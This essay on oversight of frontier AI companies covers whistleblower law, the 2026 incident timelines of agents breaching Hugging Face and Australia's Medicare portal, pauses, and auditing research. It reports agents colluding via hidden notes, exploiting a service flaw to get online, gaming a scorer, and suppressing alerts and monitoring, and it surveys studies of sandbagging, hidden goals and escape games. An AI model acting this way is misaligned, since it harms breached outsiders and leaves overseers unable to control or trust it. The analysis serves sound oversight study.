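Sometimes the facts come out only because a former employee discloses them. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that ran on GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to a letter to Altman from members of Congress Warren and Trahan.

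### What whistleblower law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law. "A Right to Warn" pointed out that these laws did not help its signatories, because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have no offence to report.

California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass its contents to their directors at least once a quarter. This gives boards a source of information that management does not fully control, but a quarterly report could come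 too late when a release is ten days away. The law may not protect a pretraining researcher such as Coxon. It would probably not cover messages like Korbak's to Greenblatt either, because outside evaluators are not on the list of recipients.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would be broader. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

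If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take their seats in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The committees could obtain the file on the three dismissals by subpoena before a new law could protect other staff who raise concerns.

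## Incident records of 2026: who knew, when, and who acted

In 2026, AI agents at several companies got into outside computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were training or testing them. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser. Agents' actions, the alarms they set off and the emails that follow all leave timestamped records. These records are harder to dispute than anyone's account of a dismissal, and they help show when people at a company could first have acted.

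Three dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the company found out, and when it told those affected or the public. A long delay before discovery suggests that the company had trouble detecting or understanding the problem, but it may also have chosen not to pay for monitoring. If the company knew about the incident and was still slow to report it, the likely reasons are its incentives or weak procedures, though it may have been checking what had happened.

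### Four incidents and their delays

| Incident | Happened | Company found out | Told those affected or the public | Delay before discovery, then after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 7–9 days, then 0–1 day |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 54 days, then at least 29 |
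| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Date missing | 30 July | 91–120 days in all for the earliest |
| Google's breach | May | Date missing | Confirmed in September | 93–152 days in all |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI, and those for Medicare come from emails and text messages that the Australian government had to table in parliament. The ranges for Anthropic and Google are wide because only the month of the earliest breach is known. Without a discovery date, nobody can tell how much of the delay came before discovery and how much came after.

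Without those dates, the companies' disclosures are hard to judge. Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's admission may have led Anthropic to search its old logs, or it may have made a known problem easier to admit. Google confirmed its breach only after press reports. It may have known since May and kept quiet for months, or its monitoring may have missed the breach until journalists reported it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, but does not date the episode.

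These cases are a small part of the total. In its complaint against OpenAI, California says the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Not all of these were confirmed attacks on outsiders. OpenAI had made only 27 of them public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which draws on NBC News. If both figures are right, more than 50 cases are missing from the public record, and the delays in the table may not be typical.

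### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a longer history of the breach than the table shows. From the table alone, the breach looks as if it was detected slowly and then disclosed promptly.

In May, agents in training were given tasks they could not complete without files from the internet, which they had no access to. Some began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in that service to get online. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. This was 46 days before agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

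On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using the notes as a message board and the software service as a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked out the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, and OpenAI deployed fixes. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

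OpenAI writes that when the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents made these repairs, they did not know about the message board or did not see its significance. One team had seen it in May and responders had seen it again in June, so the information did not get from staff to leaders, and directors would have been even further removed from it.

The decision of 27 June looks more like a failure of understanding. The people on call had the central facts but misjudged how serious they were. OpenAI does not give their reasons, and reluctance to interrupt an important test may have played a part. But it concludes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising a problem can take specialists from several teams. A responder with the same alert and the same job, but more experience of misaligned agents, might well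 have stopped the run. This is probably the clearest public case in which more technical expertise could have changed the outcome. But the expertise was missing among the on-call responders, and appointing another machine-learning professor to the board would not have supplied it.

How much of the delay came before discovery also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. If OpenAI found out on 20 July, nearly all of it did. But one of its teams saw agents online in May, and if that is when the company found out about the underlying problem, most of the delay came after discovery and the fault lies in how OpenAI handled its own warnings.

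OpenAI's managers seem not to have known about the breach itself. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, which it probably would not have done if it had known it was the source. On 19 July another alert showed agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the investigation led to Hugging Face the following day.

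Hugging Face, the victim, had been faster. Agents entered its production systems on 11 July and it cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's own timeline. The attack was on Hugging Face's servers, which gave it an advantage, but OpenAI had transcripts in which the agents wrote out their plans. OpenAI already ran automated monitors over such reasoning, but mainly where its staff used models for coding, and less in research. It now estimates that its expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate with hindsight, so the real gain may be smaller. If the estimate is roughly right, OpenAI's discovery came late partly because of where it had chosen to monitor.

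### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to its offices to study the breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

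An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets could not be exploited in the way the instructions required. Agents given these targets looked for a way to fool the automated scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents.

The investigation also offers some evidence of what outside experts can do when a company gives them access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the investigators eventually spent six days. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196. They write that both return visits greatly deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. Their account would have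 been thinner if OpenAI had kept to the original plan, which supports Korbak's case for giving METR more access.

Even with that access, the three investigators could not read all the evidence themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes), so each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day for six days. They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of the model deliberately misleading them, but could not rule out that it sometimes had. A director checking such an incident would have the same problem and much less time.

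The scope of the investigation limits what it can show about who was at fault. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's response were outside the agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and write that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they did not examine why the staff on call let the test continue in June, or why the team that saw the agents online in May did not get the leaders' attention, so the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

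### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

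OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company apparently did not notice the breach when it happened, and found it only after the Hugging Face affair prompted it to look back. The delay is therefore consistent with poor detection.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for public reports of security flaws. Nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By the time of that meeting, OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for about three weeks. Nothing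 published shows whether the news had failed to reach Altman or he knew and was unwilling to disclose it.

OpenAI has admitted handling the matter badly. Altman conceded to the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that the company had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC. OpenAI also told a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Both admissions point to weak procedures, which is a less embarrassing explanation for OpenAI than a preference for silence.

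Weak procedures could still explain OpenAI's delay. The Australian authorities had no commercial reason to withhold the news, yet it took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI may also have been sorting through dozens of incidents at once. But it took at least three times as long, even though it started with a written account of the breach.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected itself to the attack, but it told Services Australia about the Medicare breach four weeks after documenting it. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI seems to have known. A company trying to avoid bad publicity would behave this way, but so would one that dealt with the most damaging incident first, since Albanese described the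 Medicare breach as minor. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, but dates for the fifty or more unpublished incidents could. If OpenAI consistently told victims sooner when they already knew about the incident, regardless of the damage, avoiding bad publicity would be the better explanation.

### What governments have found since

Albanese's government ordered a rapid review of the Medicare breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. These include deadlines for reporting harm caused by AI, a regulator that can independently test models and fine companies, and work on a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent such harm. The agent's actions broke no existing law, and HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*,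 companies could previously choose whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

A reporting deadline that starts only when a company finds a breach can shorten the delay after discovery, but it does nothing about late discovery and could discourage the company from searching its old logs. The planned protection from penalties for companies that report in time would reduce that risk, as would an offence that applied to companies that took no reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

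US inquiries have so far produced more demands and allegations than findings. Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that members of both parties wanted information from OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general had already sent a subpoena in August, and other states had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

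California went furthest by suing OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These are different failures, because a company can choose to ignore a warning only if it has understood it. Bonta mainly blames incentives, citing a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

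California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. An order to change its practices or give up profits would matter far more. IBTimes UK also lists the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company, as a defendant. If the case goes to trial, members of the Foundation's safety committee, the SSC, may have to testify about what they knew in May and June.

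### Who held development back

OpenAI and Anthropic also restrained their own work in 2026, presumably at considerable cost.

| When | What the company did | Reason given | Who decided, on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | OpenAI stopped the cyber test, then all training and use of the research model behind the breach | To contain the incident | Responders handled the first steps; otherwise "OpenAI" |
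| 7 August | OpenAI slowed development of Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | No body named, but its safety framework required the step |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held one large run until 28 August | To secure its training systems | No body named |
| Reported 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | To improve alignment and security | Unknown |
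| 1 September | OpenAI announced limits on access to Astra's advanced cyber functions | Critical capability confirmed | No body named |
| Late September | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety problems | No body named |

Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, citing Fortune, also reports that OpenAI suspended the training of its most advanced systems that autumn. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the company's August pauses and the limits on Astra, using "we" throughout. Altman also used "we" when he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

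None of these accounts attributes a decision to the SSC, although the committee has the power to order a halt. OpenAI's technical report mentions it only at the end of the action plan, where the company writes that its investigation and repairs have gone through its established safety reviews. The committee may have demanded the pauses in private, management may have acted first because it expected such a demand, or the committee may only have heard about the decisions afterwards. Zico Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial revealed requests for delay that OpenAI had not publicised, so the company's silence is weak evidence that the committee did nothing. But OpenAI has not published enough to count these pauses as successes of board oversight.

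OpenAI's restraint on Astra came most clearly from the framework's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI slowed the work on 7 August, when it thought Astra might have reached that level, and confirmed on 1 September that it had. The company voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Management therefore followed its own rule and accepted a delay before it was certain that the rule applied.

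OpenAI itself also decided, twenty-five days after slowing the work, that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In its tests of attempts to get round the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might have caught the requests that Astra didn't refuse. In simulated tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but an overseer would need technical understanding to judge whether they were enough and whether Astra might behave differently outside a simulation. OpenAI published its verdict on 1 September but published no separate verdict from the SSC.

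The timing of OpenAI's restraint suggests that its willingness to act changed more than its expertise did. On 7 July it resumed its cyber tests, two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service. In August, with much the same managers and staff, it paused training for two weeks. In between, the company, the public, several attorneys general and prospective investors had all learned what the agents could do. Both this knowledge and the outside pressure probably influenced the decision to pause. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra only days after the Medicare breach became public, although its researchers had by then found problems with the model in testing.

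Anthropic's case is similar, though fewer details are available. On 14 August it said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the end of the month it had reported the partial pauses in the table. Neither its board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust has publicly claimed a role in them. In February, Anthropic had removed its broad commitment to pause, so the decision seems to have been largely at management's discretion.

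### A rule for the staff on call

The most easily traced power to stop work at OpenAI now belongs to staff well below the board. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure in which automated monitors should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them, and for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

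In June, the staff on call let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as in Aghion and Tirole's footnote, and treats failure to understand an alert as a reason to pause. This makes oversight less dependent on expertise, but it may also cause many needless pauses, which could tempt busy staff to dismiss alerts too quickly.

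The procedure works only if the alert arrives, but in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

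## Controlled experiments on expertise, access and incentives

OpenAI's greater caution in August 2026 could have come from better knowledge, outside pressure or both. An experiment can separate such causes by changing one condition and holding the others constant. Nobody seems to have run one on the board of a frontier AI company, so the best evidence comes from factories, games played with specially trained models, and psychology.

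### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year. The auditors were qualified. Members of each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified the teams every two years. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A typical audit cost less than the measurements alone should have, which suggests auditors often skipped some.

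Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the state's regulator. They took 473 plants, mostly textile factories, and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Other plants paid about 24,000.
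- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some plants that still used the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors reported most plants as just under the limit, where a reading was unlikely to attract attention.

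Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations where the new rules applied. A difference in expertise can't easily explain this.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that estimate, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where punishment was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half.

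The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

AI companies could adopt much of this. Embedded assessors whom a company can choose and replace are in a similar position to the old auditors. The leading companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the assessors and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few people have the skills. A well-known research group may also have more reputation to protect than a small audit firm.

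The bigger difficulty is that a second team can't recheck everything about a model the way the engineering colleges could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. It can repeat a test of whether a model can break into a server, but there is no comparable instrument for finding out whether a model has a hidden goal.

### What investigators do with more access

Researchers have studied the search for hidden goals in AI models by planting one and asking others to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to reward hack, or chase a high score in training instead of doing what its developers wanted, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the problem, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

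Three out of four is encouraging, but a game with one model and four teams can't measure how much each kind of access helps, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which they could run repeatedly. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

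The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with only a chat window, and 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, the target continued raw text outside the usual chat format, from a wide variety of openings written by another AI. When the investigator wrote the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Access to a model's internal workings helped with some models and hurt with others. On the easiest group of models, tools that used this access raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One tool, meant to make the target model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

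The investigator often failed to use what it had. It never tried the simpler version of the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs, this overseer had good evidence but misunderstood it. One model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

These results may understate what a better investigator could do, since Haiku 4.5 is no longer among the strongest models. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger investigators may need less help with their tools. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident.

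Human specialists have also struggled. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared three honest models and two that sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests. It also gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team of three or four people had 160 hours of working time to tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones.

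The team classified only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. A safety committee that relied on this verdict would have halted three harmless releases and approved a dishonest model. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than the average result from coin tosses. One team's results on five models can't establish a reliable failure rate, but they show that qualified people with plenty of access can be badly wrong.

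A more hopeful finding from the game was that training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance on that test. Honest models sometimes improved as well, so this was a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging. But an overseer can still require the company to do this training before every important test, because finding out what a model can do does not require proving that it hid something. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which underperformed unless given a password, may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own.

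### When the system is more capable than its overseer

An investigator may also fail because the system it is checking is more capable than it is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as this gap grows. They had AI models play games in which one side tries to get past the other, and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. If O is the overseer's rating in a particular game and S is the rating of the system it oversees, then:

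Chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

An overseer with a rating 400 points lower therefore wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

A model's skill at a game may not keep pace with its general ability, which the researchers measured using Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. They assumed that skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. For each game, they estimated how much each side gained from being more capable and how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

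| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success | Which side gains more from ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% | Overseen system |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Overseer |

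A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so the figure for that game is less impressive than it looks. In the other games the overseer nearly always loses. Still, in three of the four games extra ability helped the overseer more than the system, which supports the idea that more capable overseers would do better. In Backdoor Code, the more capable models were more likely to write sabotage that worked, but they did not disguise it any better.

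The estimates already allow for some help from other AI systems. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose an overseer beats a system of equal general ability 91% of the time, and both sides gain skill at the same rate as ability. It would beat a system 400 points ahead half the time. If it first checked a system 200 points ahead, which then checked the target, each check would succeed 76% of the time, and both would succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance falls to 56%. Each check is easier, but all of them must succeed, so the chances multiply, as they do for the four conditions.

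These experiments all tested AI models overseeing other AI models, so nobody can say where a human director would fall on the scale. The games are also simple. The researchers told models to behave deceptively, some of the planted sabotage would be obvious to a person, and a simulated escape is quite different from a real one.

The newer auditing experiment shows that an overseer can fail even without such a gap. Its models were based on Llama 3.3, an older system that was probably less capable than the investigator, yet average success across the tools was only 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. How a developer had trained a model strongly affected how hard its secret was to find, so a more capable overseer is not guaranteed to find it.

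### Whether skill protects people from bias

People sometimes use their intelligence to defend what they would like to be true. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested two explanations of why the public keeps arguing about risks despite good evidence. One is that people lack the knowledge and skill to follow the evidence, and the other is that they use their skill to protect their group's views.

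Kahan and colleagues asked participants to interpret data from a study. When the researchers presented the data as results about a gun-control ban, answers divided along political lines and were less accurate than when the same data concerned something else. People who were good with numbers divided more than others, which suggests that a lack of skill was not the cause. The researchers concluded that these people used their ability selectively, checking the arithmetic only when the result was unwelcome.

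The finding that skill makes bias worse is surprising, so a single experiment on a very divisive subject in one country should not carry much weight. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues noted that most such research had dealt with American liberals and conservatives arguing about guns, and they ran a modified version with Europeans. Other researchers retested the idea in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). The argument about company boards needs only the weaker claim that being good with numbers does not reliably stop people from reasoning toward the answer they want.

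A director who owns shares in the company, or who has publicly defended it, may want a test result to be harmless. If she also understands the test, she has more ways to explain away a bad result. She can object that the sample was small or the prompts unrealistic, and sometimes she will be right, so others will find it hard to tell her judgement from wishful thinking. However, political loyalty differs from a financial interest, and nobody has shown that the effect is as strong in a boardroom.

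The auditors in Gujarat probably did not deceive themselves, since someone who invents a reading without visiting the boiler knows it is invented. Repeating the measurements works well against that kind of dishonesty but less well against sincere bias, because a second reviewer with the same loyalties could misread the result in the same way. A reviewer with nothing to gain from either answer is a better remedy for sincere bias.

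### The argument for more intelligent overseers

Some people think all these remedies are too modest because even the best human minds are not good enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the risk of extinction from AI, says in *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get to alignment* (2023) that 30 to 50 more years of hard work would not be enough to solve the alignment problem unless people first became more intelligent. He also thinks present institutions can't distinguish real alignment research from bogus work.

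*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that some problems may be too hard for the best scientists alive. Aligning a superintelligence looks like one of them, partly because it has to work on the first critical try.

On this view, handing the problem to an AI does not help. An AI clever enough to solve a problem that defeats the best researchers would also be clever enough to be dangerous. Nobody could train it for this task alone, because there is no set of known right answers to train it on. If it produced a plan, people could not check whether the plan was safe. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that more intelligent humans would avoid these problems because they would start with human motives and other people could usually follow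 their reasoning.

If this is right, appointing leading researchers to boards won't be enough, because no living person knows enough to do the job. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* proposes creating many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. Roughly one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so there is about a 1% chance that anyone among eight billion people has.

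*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) gives a simpler argument for human intelligence amplification (HIA). It holds that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. This is reasonable, but it does not show how much raising intelligence would help. The starting assumption may also be wrong, since a less intelligent humanity might have taken much longer to build dangerous AI. Enhanced people also might not choose to work on safety, and AI companies would presumably try very hard to hire them.

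An online comment on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* objects that a person with an IQ of 200 might still be unable to control an AI with the equivalent of 2,000. This would be a serious problem if enhanced people had to oversee such an AI, but advocates of enhancement mainly want them to solve alignment before anyone builds one. The advocates do not expect enhanced humans to keep up with AI if its development continues without restraint. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers no and compares the idea to entering a cyborg horse in a race against cars.

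Even enhancement, the plan of the people who most doubt human understanding, therefore depends on a long delay in AI development, which somebody must first have the power to enforce.

### Judging managers and judging AI systems

The argument is much stronger for judging an advanced AI system than for judging the people who run a company. Directors and managers have roughly the same kind of mind, and OpenAI's directors in 2023 did not need technical expertise to decide whether to trust their chief executive. Greater intelligence might have helped them a little, but it would not have given them the facts that management withheld, or have stopped the staff from leaving. Managers could also use the same enhancement, which would cancel part of the benefit, as happens with AI in Ferreira and Li's model.

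*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that an organisation achieves. Capacity includes expertise, staff and monitoring tools. An organisation can have plenty of it and still do little checking, out of negligence or to save money. More intelligent overseers would add to capacity. The auditors in Gujarat already had enough capacity for their task, and they did it much better once their incentives changed.

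An AI system, unlike a manager, could be too difficult for its overseers to judge. This was not the main problem in the Hugging Face break-in, where people could read the agents' plans, but it could become the main problem if people can see less of new models' reasoning. Overseers would then be in the same position as the team that accused three honest models.

That team might have needed better methods more than greater intelligence. A single training example restored the hidden abilities it was looking for, and in the other auditing experiment a well-designed tool made the same investigator much more successful. Yudkowsky's side can reasonably reply that researchers could tell these methods worked only because they had planted the faults themselves. The trial in Gujarat also relied on measurements that people trusted. With a system far more capable than any human, there might be no known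 answer to check results against, and a method that had worked on weaker models could fail without anyone noticing. Experiments of this kind can't rule that out, because each needs somebody who knows the right answer.

An overseer who can't judge such a system can still withhold approval until she gets evidence she can check, as in Aghion and Tirole's footnote. To do that, she has to recognise how little anyone knows, be willing to delay a valuable product, and have a veto that management can't ignore.

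## Inquiries and statistics from finance and aviation

Nobody has published a full account of what the directors of a frontier AI company read, asked and understood before a bad decision. Official investigators have written such accounts of overseers in older industries, using subpoenas, sworn testimony and the original files. Economists can also compare the boards of many banks statistically, which they can't do with only a handful of AI companies.

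### The examiners who never checked Madoff's trades

In December 2008 the financier Bernard Madoff confessed to running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had looked into his investment advisory business five times and missed the fraud. Its inspector general searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people to find out why. Kotz (2009) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992.

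The examiners had information pointing to fraud. A 2005 complaint, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In 2004 the SEC had come across emails from another firm whose employees had invested with Madoff. Using public information, those employees had worked out that he could not be trading options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) on the scale he claimed, because the exchanges did not handle enough of them and nobody could have taken the other side of such large private trades.

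The SEC's teams were relatively inexperienced and did little with this. In 2004 and 2005 they looked mainly for front-running, which is trading on advance knowledge of clients' orders. They caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. He once attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*. The enforcement staff who handled the 2005 complaint doubted it almost immediately, and Kotz found that they had failed to appreciate the significance of its analysis.

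One simple check would probably have exposed him. Kotz's outside experts said that the most critical step in a Ponzi inquiry is to confirm the trades with an independent third party, and the SEC never did it:

- In 1992 it wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, an independent clearing agency, but got them from Madoff.
- In one of the later examinations, staff drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers for trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
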